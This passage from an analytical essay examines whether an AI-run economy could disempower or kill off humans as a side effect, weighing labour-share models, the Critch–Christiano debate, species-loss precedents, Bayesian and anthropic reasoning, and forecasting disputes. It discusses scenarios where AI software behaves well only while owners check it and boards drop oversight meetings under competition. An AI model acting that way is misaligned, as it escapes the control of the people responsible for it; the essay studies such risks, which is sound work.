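where *K* is the amount of machinery and buildings, *L* is the number of workers and *a* is the share of income that goes to labour. In the United States that share has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence as AI replaces them. The table shows how much an economy would still produce if most of its workers died and its machinery survived.

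| Workers left | Labour earns 60% of income | Labour earns 5% | Labour earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 66% | 97% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 79% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 50% | 100% |

When labour earns 5 per cent of income, the economy can lose 99 per cent of its workers and still produce nearly four-fifths as much as before. The automatic limit on damage therefore almost disappears well before machines do every job. But the formula is crude because it assumes that machines can smoothly replace people. A real economy might stop if it lost the few thousand engineers who keep the power grid running.

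If the same harvests failed in an economy run entirely by machines, people would starve, but the factories would lose no workers and would still sell to other factories. Output and pollution would grow, and the next harvest would be worse. Strikes would achieve nothing, because no one would rely on human labor. If machines also did the policing, there would be no human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, stock markets gradually lose their connection to human prosperity as robots increasingly serve other robots, so a famine might not lower share prices.

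Machines have different physical needs from ours. Computer chips routinely run at over 60°C, and solar panels don't need fertile soil. An economy could therefore keep all its machines in good condition while leaving people nothing to eat.

However, a company without workers may still have human owners, who need breathable air. If its software does what they want, that need limits the company's pollution even though production no longer depends on people. Full automation removes the company's dependence on a habitable planet only if the owners also lose control of what it does or can protect themselves while everyone else suffers.

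### Why economies and states have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have looked after people partly because they needed them. People can influence an economy or a government deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but much of their influence comes from being needed. Governments have relied on citizens for taxes, work and military service, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them.

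The paper's example of weaker dependence is the "rentier state", a country whose government is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such a government can use this money to keep the elite and the army loyal, and give less attention to everyone else. But Kuwait and Qatar, both rentier states, provide their citizens with free or heavily subsidised healthcare. Rentier governments also still need some citizens to run ministries and fight wars, so they can't show what a state that needed nobody would do.

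Kulveit and colleagues also claim that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs, but China's Communist Party stayed in power through a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. It did abandon the policies that had caused the famine, partly because starving farmers couldn't go on feeding the cities. The government's dependence on farmers seems to have limited the damage, but only after an enormous number of deaths.

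If AI supplied the work, the tax revenue and the soldiers, even this limit could disappear. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people may get richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or markets stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on.

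Only absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction by this route, and the paper says little about how the last survivors would die. It argues that extinction is plausible because human flourishing requires resources that are substantial on a global scale, but keeping a few thousand people alive requires far less.

### Could people keep control without being needed?

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen says he finds no real argument in the paper that AIs would collude against humans. He points out that any individual would already be helpless against a society that united to exploit them, yet this hardly ever happens, because people don't collude that well. He expects AI systems in China and America to be just as disunited, and predicts "checks and balances forever".

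Checks and balances between AI companies would protect people only if some of the companies had a reason to take people's side. They are a good reply to a story about a conspiracy, but companies can harm people without conspiring. Two companies bidding against each other for a field will raise its price, and a farmer may no longer be able to afford it. Pollution doesn't require collusion either.

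Human owners could give polluters a reason to keep the planet habitable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even when people no longer earn wages, they will still own the machines and receive the income. If AIs earned wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down, and governments could tax the rest. The essay therefore predicts that power will end up with a few people rather than with none. It calls for concrete cases where companies would have strong incentives to harm everyone, such as by emitting huge amounts of pollution or ending food production, and argues that the cases it considers are unconvincing.

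This objection is especially strong against the claim that humans would go extinct. If a dozen people owned everything, life could be terrible for the rest of us, but those dozen would still want to live. They might not need a habitable planet to do so. The essay suggests that, at worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AIs competed outside. The bunker would protect very few people, but it would prevent extinction for as long as it worked.

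Kulveit replied under the essay that ownership is less secure than it looks. Property rights exist only while a state enforces them, and people may have little say over money that someone collects in their name. Britain's tax authority, for example, still works in the name of the king, who doesn't decide how to spend the revenue. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that formal authority could outlast effective influence. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power subtly and gradually, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II. The example is also a poor guide to extinction, because the present king can still easily meet his basic needs.

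Voting is another possible safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit calls this kind of answer a shell game. People trust the state to control the economy, then culture to control the state, and so on, but all of these come to rely on humans less at the same time. Anyone who counts on voting therefore needs to explain why governments would keep obeying the results, though the argument doesn't show that voting will fail.

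*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That improvement still depends on people to build the chip factories, mine the copper and repair the power lines. If social breakdown disrupted that work before machines could take it over, the AI economy would stall along with the human one.

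### The exchange between Christiano and Critch

The companies in Critch's production web build factories and supply them with electricity. In 2021, in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Christiano asked why their software, if it serves its owners, doesn't work just as hard to secure food and oxygen when those run short.

Critch answered that the companies would fail to strike a bargain. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with the software that runs the business, to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have begun to skip theirs. The software may warn that without meetings its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping meetings, but none manages to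 arrange it. The companies do reach deals on simple goals like raising production, but deals to protect people are harder to make, so protection gradually weakens.

Christiano replied that this is an ordinary case of software failing its owners. A system that behaves well only when someone can check, and that understands its actions will lead to its owner's death, is a central example of what AI alignment research tries to prevent. Critch was willing to call the companies misaligned, but he blamed competition for their misalignment.

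They also disagreed about how much a company would gain by neglecting people. Christiano compared an economy that reinvests 99 per cent of its income with a group that reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, Christiano estimated, the group's share of it would have fallen by about half. A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, *G* is the growth of the whole economy, *s* is the group's savings rate and *S* is everyone else's, then the group keeps

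*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

of its original share. For Christiano's numbers this is 69 per cent.

The outcome is very different for people who save less. Christiano put the world's savings rate at about 25 per cent, and a group that saved only that much would keep 0.1 per cent of its original share. It would still be ten times as rich as before, because the economy had grown so much. Whether it could afford enough food would depend on the price. If machines made food cheaper every year, being ten times as rich would be plenty. If machines were bidding for the same farmland, the group's share would matter more, and it would have almost no money to bid compared with the machines.

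"Keeping humans alive" can mean feeding everyone or feeding just enough people to avoid extinction, and the first takes far more land. By the previous section's estimates, an economy that ran on solar farms would give up a third of the energy available from farmland and pasture if it spared all the cropland, which would put it at a serious disadvantage against a rival that spared none. If it spared only enough to feed 5,000 people, it would give up almost no energy. Christiano's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt mass starvation.

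Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but was more worried about the early years. Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One develops a subculture that cares only about efficiency and power. The subculture makes that culture slightly more productive, too gradually to alarm anyone, and the other culture copies it to keep up. By the time the leaders understand what has happened, they can no longer suppress the subculture.

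Christiano kept asking where the advantage would come from, since people who care about human welfare can also invest nearly all their money and use the proceeds later. Critch suggested that the parts of each culture devoted to production would cooperate unusually well with one another. Christiano wanted a concrete example, and asked why American widget makers would share their methods with Chinese ones instead of selling them. Critch decided to address the confusions in a later post, and they left the question open.

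Carl Shulman, another researcher, asked why the major powers wouldn't step in. Shulman estimated that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together make up about two-fifths of the world economy, and argued that they are willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than extinction. If honest AI advisers told national leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else, Shulman expected them to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war rather than as they have to climate change. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance this century of a race between cultures that ends in involuntary extinction, compared with at most about 3 per cent for a takeover of the world by a single power.

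For Christiano to be right, AI systems have to serve their owners even when nobody is checking, and the owners have to keep real control of their property. Protecting people must also take few resources compared with what a rival could gain by not protecting them. For Critch to be right, early advantages have to build up faster than governments react, and something has to prevent more careful companies from matching them. It must also be too late to reverse the loss of control by the time people agree that they want to.

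The disagreement affects how much we can learn from climate change. If Christiano is right, extinction through the production web would require companies to fail their own shareholders so badly that the shareholders die. Climate change is not an example of that, because oil companies have mostly done what their shareholders wanted, which was to make money.

### Extinctions of other species

Human activity has already wiped out other species as a side effect. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for governments, estimated in 2019 that about a million species of animals and plants were threatened with extinction. The largest cause on land was land-use change, especially for farming. IPBES also found that over 500,000 land species already had too little habitat to survive in the long term unless people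 restored some of it.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the main global record of species at risk. By October 2025 it had assessed 172,620 species and classed 48,646 of them as threatened. It lists around 900 as extinct since 1500. Hunting and introduced predators caused many of these extinctions, so habitat loss does not account for all of them.

The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived only in the coastal dunes of San Francisco, is a clear case of habitat loss. Its caterpillars fed on plants that grew in the sand. As the city expanded, builders covered the dunes with houses and streets. In 1875 the entomologist Hermann Behr wrote that the place where the butterfly used to live had become building lots. Collectors caught the last known specimens in the early 1940s. Nobody set out to exterminate the butterfly, and its disappearance did not slow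 the city's growth.

The Xerces blue was easy to destroy by accident because its range was small. Botanists once thought that farmers had wiped out about 90 plant species by clearing Centinela, a single ridge in Ecuador. In 2024 Dawson White and colleagues reported that almost all of those species also grow elsewhere. Humans live on every continent, so losing any one region wouldn't make them extinct.

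But even a numerous and widespread species can have a weak point. In the 1870s trillions of Rocky Mountain locusts swarmed across western North America, but nobody has recorded a live one since 1902. The leading explanation is that settlers ploughed and grazed the few river valleys where the locusts bred between outbreaks. People have no such breeding ground. The nearest equivalent is the atmosphere, which everyone shares, so a sufficiently poisonous gas could reach survivors anywhere.

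The IUCN classes every species of non-human great ape, our closest relatives, as endangered or critically endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests. None has died out yet, partly because people have protected some of their habitat. Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2021 that conservation had prevented at least 28 extinctions of birds and mammals since 1993. People often saved these species without needing them, which supports Christiano's view that a little concern from powerful actors can do a lot to protect weaker species.

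Species loss shows that side effects can continue until extinction when the actors causing them don't need the victims. But humans, unlike the butterflies, can buy their habitat, vote against its destruction or build an artificial one, at least for now.

### Can we combine the two precedents?

It is tempting to take the coordination failure from climate change and the ending from species loss. Together they seem to cover the whole route to extinction. But each case has features that the other lacks:

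| | Climate change | Species loss | AI economy that causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do those causing the damage need the victims? | Yes, though some victims much more than others | Often not | No |
| Can the victims resist? | Yes, though not equally | No | Not effectively |
| Does stopping require rivals to cooperate? | Often | Sometimes | Yes, in Critch's version |
| Has it caused extinction? | Not of humans | Yes | Unknown |

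Most of San Francisco's builders had no wish to save the Xerces blue butterfly, and a single city government could have protected its dunes, so its loss wasn't a failure of coordination. Climate change does involve rivals who might all prefer a better outcome, but they need many of the people they harm. We therefore can't multiply a rate of political failure taken from climate change by a rate of extinction taken from wildlife, which had no way to respond.

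The two precedents make more sense as two stages in a sequence. At first the AI economy needs people, and they could restrain it. They don't, because the harm is still small and disputed and some of them are making money from the activity that causes it, as happened with fossil fuels. Then machines take over the remaining work, along with policing and defence. People are then more like the forest animals, and damage they could once have prevented becomes lethal.

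This sequence requires the economy to stop needing human workers before the damage becomes severe. If harvests fail while companies still need workers, output will fall and people will have the motive and the means to shut the factories down. For damage caused by taking land, that order seems plausible. Solar farms would need to supply many times the world's present energy use before they covered all the cropland, and an economy that still depends on human labour is unlikely to grow that much in a decade or two. Pollution could become severe earlier, while companies still needed workers, and that need would limit it.

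People would also have to let the handover happen. Unlike forest animals, they can see it coming, and they could insist on keeping control of power stations or armies, or ownership of companies. In neither precedent do those who hold nearly all the power give it up to others who don't need them.

The Beothuk, an Indigenous people of Newfoundland, are a closer case because the victims were human. They lived partly on fish and seals from the coast. European settlers took over the coast for their own fisheries and had little need of the Beothuk as workers or trading partners. Hunger, disease and violence reduced the Beothuk's numbers, and Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in 1829. Being able to bargain and build did not save them as a people, though some descendants may have survived in neighbouring groups. The comparison is limited because settlers also killed Beothuk deliberately,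 and because the Beothuk never controlled the settlers' economy and so had no chance to keep it dependent on them.

Neither climate change nor species loss shows whether people would give up their power to AI, so the best evidence may come from watching whether they do. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. If those figures rose quickly while farmland and air were still in good condition, the AI economy would be growing less dependent on people before environmental damage gave them a strong reason to act.

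## How much does a record without extinction lower its probability?

Until someone collects figures like those, we have to use the past to judge the danger. Pessimists tend to cite the climate record, in which people have let damage build up for decades, while optimists tend to point out that nothing has killed everyone so far, including two and a half centuries of industry.

We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far each record should change our minds. We multiply the odds we gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

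The mechanism claim comes out well. Suppose a record like that of climate change has a probability of 0.7 if competing actors tend not to stop shared damage in time, and 0.1 if they tend to stop it. The likelihood ratio is 7, so someone who began at 50 per cent (even odds) should move to odds of 7 to 1:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 87.5%.

This calculation uses only the case that went badly. If the rescue of the ozone layer had a probability of 0.3 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, including it would bring the figure back down to 72 per cent. Most people also knew about climate change before they heard any argument about AI. If their 50 per cent already reflects it, they count the same evidence twice when they update on it again.

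For the severity claim, the relevant record is survival. One hypothesis is that something always limits damage before it reaches extinction. The other is that the limits hold only while the economy depends on people, and suppose we give this one a 20 per cent chance. If damage is always limited, survival so far was certain. If the limits depend on human dependence, survival was still very likely, say 0.95, because every economy so far has needed people. The update is then

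(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 1) = 19.2%.

Humanity's survival throughout its history has lowered the probability of extinction by less than one percentage point, just as a dry ceiling during a drought is little evidence that the roof is sound.

### From one link to the whole argument

Extinction as a side effect requires several things to go wrong, so we multiply the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. The table adds two more requirements, and in this example neither record changes their probabilities.

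| Link | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competing actors tend not to stop shared damage in time | 50% | 87.5% |
| An economy of many AI systems comes to run without people | 20% | 20% |
| The limits on damage depend on the economy needing people | 20% | 19.2% |
| Without those limits, the damage reaches every survivor | 10% | 10% |
| All four | 0.20% | 0.34% |

The climate record made the first link much more likely, but the whole argument went only from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 300. No other evidence about the first link could have done much better. Let *p* be the probability of one link and *R* the probability of all the others given that one, so that the product is *p* × *R*. Evidence that bears only on the first link changes *p* to some new value *p*′ and leaves *R* alone. It therefore multiplies the product by *p*′/*p*, and since *p*′ can't be more than 1, the product can grow by a factor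 of at most

1/*p*.

For someone who starts at 50 per cent, a thousand examples of failed coordination could at most double the probability of extinction. The bound is looser for people who start out more sceptical:

| Probability of the first link before | After the climate record | Whole argument grows by | Most it could grow by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 5.4 times | 20 times |
| 50% | 87.5% | 1.75 times | 2 times |
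| 90% | 98% | 1.09 times | 1.11 times |

As evidence, climate change should therefore matter most to people who doubted that competing actors could seriously damage conditions they share. The bound applies to each link separately. If the climate record also made it seem likelier that people would let an economy run without them, the second link's probability would rise too, within its own bound.

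Multiplying single numbers can also hide how uncertain each one is. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent and warns that averages are misleading when uncertainty about the links in an argument spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose an argument has two links, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 50 per cent or 0.5 per cent. The average of the product is about 6 per cent, but in three of the four combinations the product is 0.25 per cent or less.

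### Is the base rate zero?

An event that has never happened can still have a substantial probability. Every living species has survived so far, and so had the Xerces blue butterfly until it went extinct in the 1940s. Contrary to a common reply to warnings about extinction, the fact that humans have never died out doesn't mean forecasts should start from a base rate of zero.

Laplace's rule of succession, a classic way to handle a record with no failures, estimates the chance of an event as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if it has happened *s* times in *n* trials. When *s* is zero, the estimate depends only on what we count as a trial. If each century of human existence counts, there have been about 2,000 trials, and the rule gives a 0.05 per cent chance of extinction per century. If only centuries of industry count, there have been two and a half, and it gives 22 per cent. If only centuries with a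 fully automated economy count, there have been none, and it gives 50 per cent, its starting value without data. The comparison shows that a record without extinction is strong evidence only about causes that have had many chances to produce it. None of these figures is a good estimate of the danger from AI.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the survival record for the job it suits, which is to limit the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. They assume a constant annual rate of extinction, *μ*, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is

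*e*^(−*μt*).

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of natural extinction had been above 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million, so we can be nearly certain that the risk is lower. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given our ancestors about a 1 in 10 chance of surviving, so the risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000.

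The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude climate change and nuclear weapons, and they mention artificial general intelligence as a possible future danger. They also show that a new danger could easily exceed the bound. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only 1 nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times the bound of 1 in 14,000.

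The same formula gives people a 1 in 10 chance of surviving 250 years of industry if the annual risk is about 1 in 110. The 200,000 years of human history count against natural risks above 1 in 87,000 a year, but the industrial record counts equally strongly only against risks above 1 in 110 a year, or about 60 per cent per century. Even this limit assumes that the steam engines of 1780 are a fair test of modern industry. No economy has yet run without people, so for that case *t* is zero and *e*^(−*μt*) is 1 whatever the risk, which means the record does not lower the probability of extinction at all.

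### Would anyone be left to see the bad outcomes?

Another worry about records of survival is that only survivors can consult them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this selection effect makes us underestimate the chance of very deadly events.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving one. Out of 100 planets like ours, we would expect 50 to have no eruption and humans to survive on five of the other 50. That leaves 55 planets with people on them, and only five of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. If people on those 55 planets took 1 in 11 as the chance of an eruption, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events, and for events that would certainly kill everyone,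 Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether an effect like this could undermine their bound. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any scientist will look back on a long history of survival, however dangerous the world. They modelled the step to science as a chance event and found that the bounds moved by less than a factor of two, even if science would normally take billions of years to appear. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history. The bound fails only if science takes a very long and nearly fixed time to develop. They find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in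 Europe.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that even this correction is unnecessary. Survivors on dangerous planets see fewer eruptions than they should expect. But dangerous planets also have fewer survivors, so our existence is evidence that our planet is fairly safe. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel exactly, so the observed rate is a good guide to the true one.

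Suppose people living with the same volcano find that it erupted once in eleven periods of a million years. If the true chance of an eruption per period were 1 in 2, only about 1 planet in 700 would still have anyone on it after eleven periods. If it were 1 in 11, about 39 planets in 100 would. Survivors on the more dangerous planets are more likely to find exactly one eruption, but there are so few of them that surviving and finding one eruption is still about 70 times as probable if the true chance is 1 in 11. Survivors will see a rate 5.5 times too low if the true chance is 1 in 2, but that doesn't mean survivors who see a rate of 1 in 11 should multiply it by 5.5.

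Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and would have survived to record our extinction. She and a human scientist know the same facts about the Earth's eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate of the risk, even though only she could have seen a fatal one. Other critics use a version of Russian roulette in which you pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one almost always fires and the other almost never does. If you pull the trigger, survive and have to play again, you should keep the same gun, even though you could never have observed it firing.

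Thomas acknowledges that this conclusion depends on a disputed view about how to treat the fact of one's own existence. Some critics of the anthropic shadow accept that it could still arise if there were many inhabited planets and we compared ourselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. That restriction seems arbitrary, and I find no strong reason to prefer it.

The dispute over correcting the survival record for selection hardly matters for an AI economy, because the record contains so little information about this danger. If Thomas is right, survival lowers the 20 per cent in the severity example to 19.2. If we treat survival as something we were bound to observe, it has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses and the figure stays at 20.

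### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Selection effects don't hide disasters that people survived, and there have been many. If we know how often wars and epidemics kill a thousand or a million people, perhaps we can extend the pattern to estimate how often they would kill all eight billion of us.

The usual tool is a power law. In the simple form that Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives for pandemics, the chance that a disaster kills more than *x* people is

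*L* × *x*^(−*α*),

where *L* is a constant and the exponent *α* sets how quickly larger disasters become rarer. Multiplying the death toll by 100 always multiplies the chance by 100^(−*α*), whether we go from ten deaths to a thousand or from 1 per cent of humanity to all of it. So if a disaster has killed 1 per cent of humanity, the chance that it goes on to kill 100 per cent is 10 per cent with an exponent of 0.5 and 1 per cent with an exponent of 1.

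Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, use this method for biological weapons and call it "naive". They take an exponent of 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism, which implies that about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. For wars they use 0.41, which implies that about 1 war in 10,000 would do so. They assume that a tenth of such disasters would end in extinction, for example because society broke down afterwards. With one attack a year, the annual extinction risk from terrorism would be 1.4 in a million.

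The assumed tenth matters as much as the power law, and it can't be estimated from past attacks because none has come anywhere near killing 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their figures as rough guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They add that a historical method leaves out new technology, which they consider the main source of future risk.

The choice of curve is just as uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They estimated a power-law exponent of about 0.6, low enough that the average death toll would be infinite if the power law had no upper limit. Because a disease can't kill more people than there are, they used a formula that matches a power law for ordinary epidemics but falls below it as deaths approach the world's population.

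Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal curve to the death tolls of the same epidemics, which means that the logarithms of the tolls follow a bell curve. Artificial data from that curve looked just like the real data in the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used. Corral also found that the power law's exponent was unstable, rising as the analysis excluded more of the smaller epidemics.

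These curves look alike over most of the range where there are data, but they differ greatly at the extreme end. The table applies each curve to the step from 1 per cent of humanity dying to everyone dying, assuming a world population of 7.7 billion for the epidemics.

| Curve | Chance that a disaster that kills 1% kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 0.34 (Corral's fit to epidemics above about 33,000 deaths) | 21% |
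| Power law, exponent 0.41 (wars) | 15% |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 (chemical and biological terrorism) | 10% |
| Power law, exponent 0.62 (Cirillo and Taleb, ignoring the cap) | 6% |
| Log-normal (Corral) | 2% |
| Power law, exponent 1 | 1% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, with the cap | 0.9% for all but one person, zero for everyone |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 0.01% |

Four of the rows come from the same 72 epidemics. The zero in Cirillo and Taleb's row comes from their formula, which approaches the cap without ever reaching it, and not from medical evidence. The formula suits their purpose of estimating average losses but is no basis for judging whether a disease could kill everyone.

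A power law also assumes that nothing important changes between the small disasters and the largest one, but people who argue over the severity claim disagree about this. The last 1 per cent of people could be much harder to kill than the first, because some would survive in remote places. On the other hand, an economy that no longer needed people could remove a limit that had stopped every earlier disaster.

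### Does AI extinction have a reference class?

Extrapolation works much better for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to the damage it does. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nothing comparable exists for AI.

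A forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events (a reference class), a trusted model of how the world works, or personal judgement. Car insurers can use reference classes because they have records of many similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They think there is no adequate model either, so forecasters have only personal judgement, which differs enormously from person to person.

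Their main example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median for "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, was 0.38 per cent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds. In a later project by the institute, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

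Forecasters' track records can't easily show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. By one standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart confidently. The second forecaster could rate one-in-a-million dangers at 1 per cent for a whole career without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base costly restrictions on such estimates, and should choose policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible.

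Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. People can forecast usefully even without a clear reference class. In December 2021, while commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, Metaculus users put the chance at 34 per cent. They raised it to 70 per cent by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But unlike human extinction, invasions have happened many times, and this question had an answer within weeks.

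Hickman also argues that numbers show how people would react to new evidence. In one example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance of a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day at 1 per cent. Hickman suggests that if the attack happened, the sceptic might raise the risk to one in a thousand. That would be inconsistent, because an event with a 1 per cent chance can raise the probability of anything else by a factor of at most 100, so the sceptic could go no higher than one in ten thousand. If anything, the mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

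Shorter-term forecasts provide some evidence about whose picture of AI is more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well across all subjects. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters' numbers if we use any. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, since someone could predict AI test scores perfectly without knowing whether machines would leave people any farmland.

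A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make a similar point about very low estimates. If we think the right figure is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, our overall probability should be about 1 in 200, much closer to the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom, but that is a view about how governments should act under uncertainty and doesn't make the risk smaller.

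Their objection is weaker for some links in the argument for side-effect extinction, because those links have reference classes. Many industries have cut pollution or failed to, and many firms have replaced workers with machines. Forecasters could also build a record on the early links within a few years, for instance by predicting what share of corporate decisions AI systems will make or how fast solar farms will spread across cropland. They couldn't build one on the last link. If everyone died, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and if not, a forecast of 1 per cent and a forecast of one in a million would look equally good.

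## Which published arguments claim too much, and which too little?

No record can test the last link, so writers who think an AI economy could kill everyone have to argue for it step by step. Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for such arguments, requiring separate support for a first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover. They separate these steps because global disruption doesn't imply the collapse of civilisation, and collapse doesn't imply extinction. Several arguments that cite climate change skip one of these steps, as do some reassuring arguments.

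### From accumulating harm to collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* proposes an "accumulative hypothesis", in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to "other global existential threats such as climate change", where emissions that each seem minor may together change the climate irreversibly. The comparison supports the claim that small harms can build up, but not the claim that they could add up to an existential catastrophe, because climate change hasn't caused an unrecoverable collapse and Kasirzadeh doesn't argue that it will. A footnote in the paper quotes Ord's view that the main uncertainty about climate change is "just how bad it will be".

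Greenhouse gases are also unusually easy to add up, since every tonne of carbon dioxide goes into the same air and has much the same effect. The AI harms Kasirzadeh describes include disinformation, hacking, surveillance and unemployment. A faked video and a lost job don't add up in that way, so these harms can build towards a collapse only if they make one another worse. Kasirzadeh therefore relies on two ideas from the study of complex systems: cascades, in which one failure causes others, and thresholds, beyond which a small change has a sudden, large effect.

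A simple model shows why these ideas deserve attention. Suppose each failure in a network causes *r* further failures on average. If *r* is less than 1, a single failure leads to an average total of

1/(1 − *r*)

failures. That is 2 failures when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Above 1, failures can spread until they run out of connected parts. Harms that slowly raised *r* might attract little notice, and then a trigger that once did almost no damage could bring down most of the network.

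But the model leaves out repair. In 2003 a cascade of failures cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and engineers restored most of it within about two days. For a collapse to be permanent, the failures would also have to destroy the means of repair and stop people from ever rebuilding them. Damage can obstruct repair for a while, as in Sienicki and Sienicki's example of a communications failure that hampers the emergency response and so prolongs the failure. They add that such feedback may stay within bounds, and that models of cascading networks don't by themselves establish a route to extinction or permanent loss.

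Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, but the story leaves out the most important step, which is how a terrible crisis becomes irreversible. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, years of faked news make it hard to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. By the end, recovery is "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse is possible.

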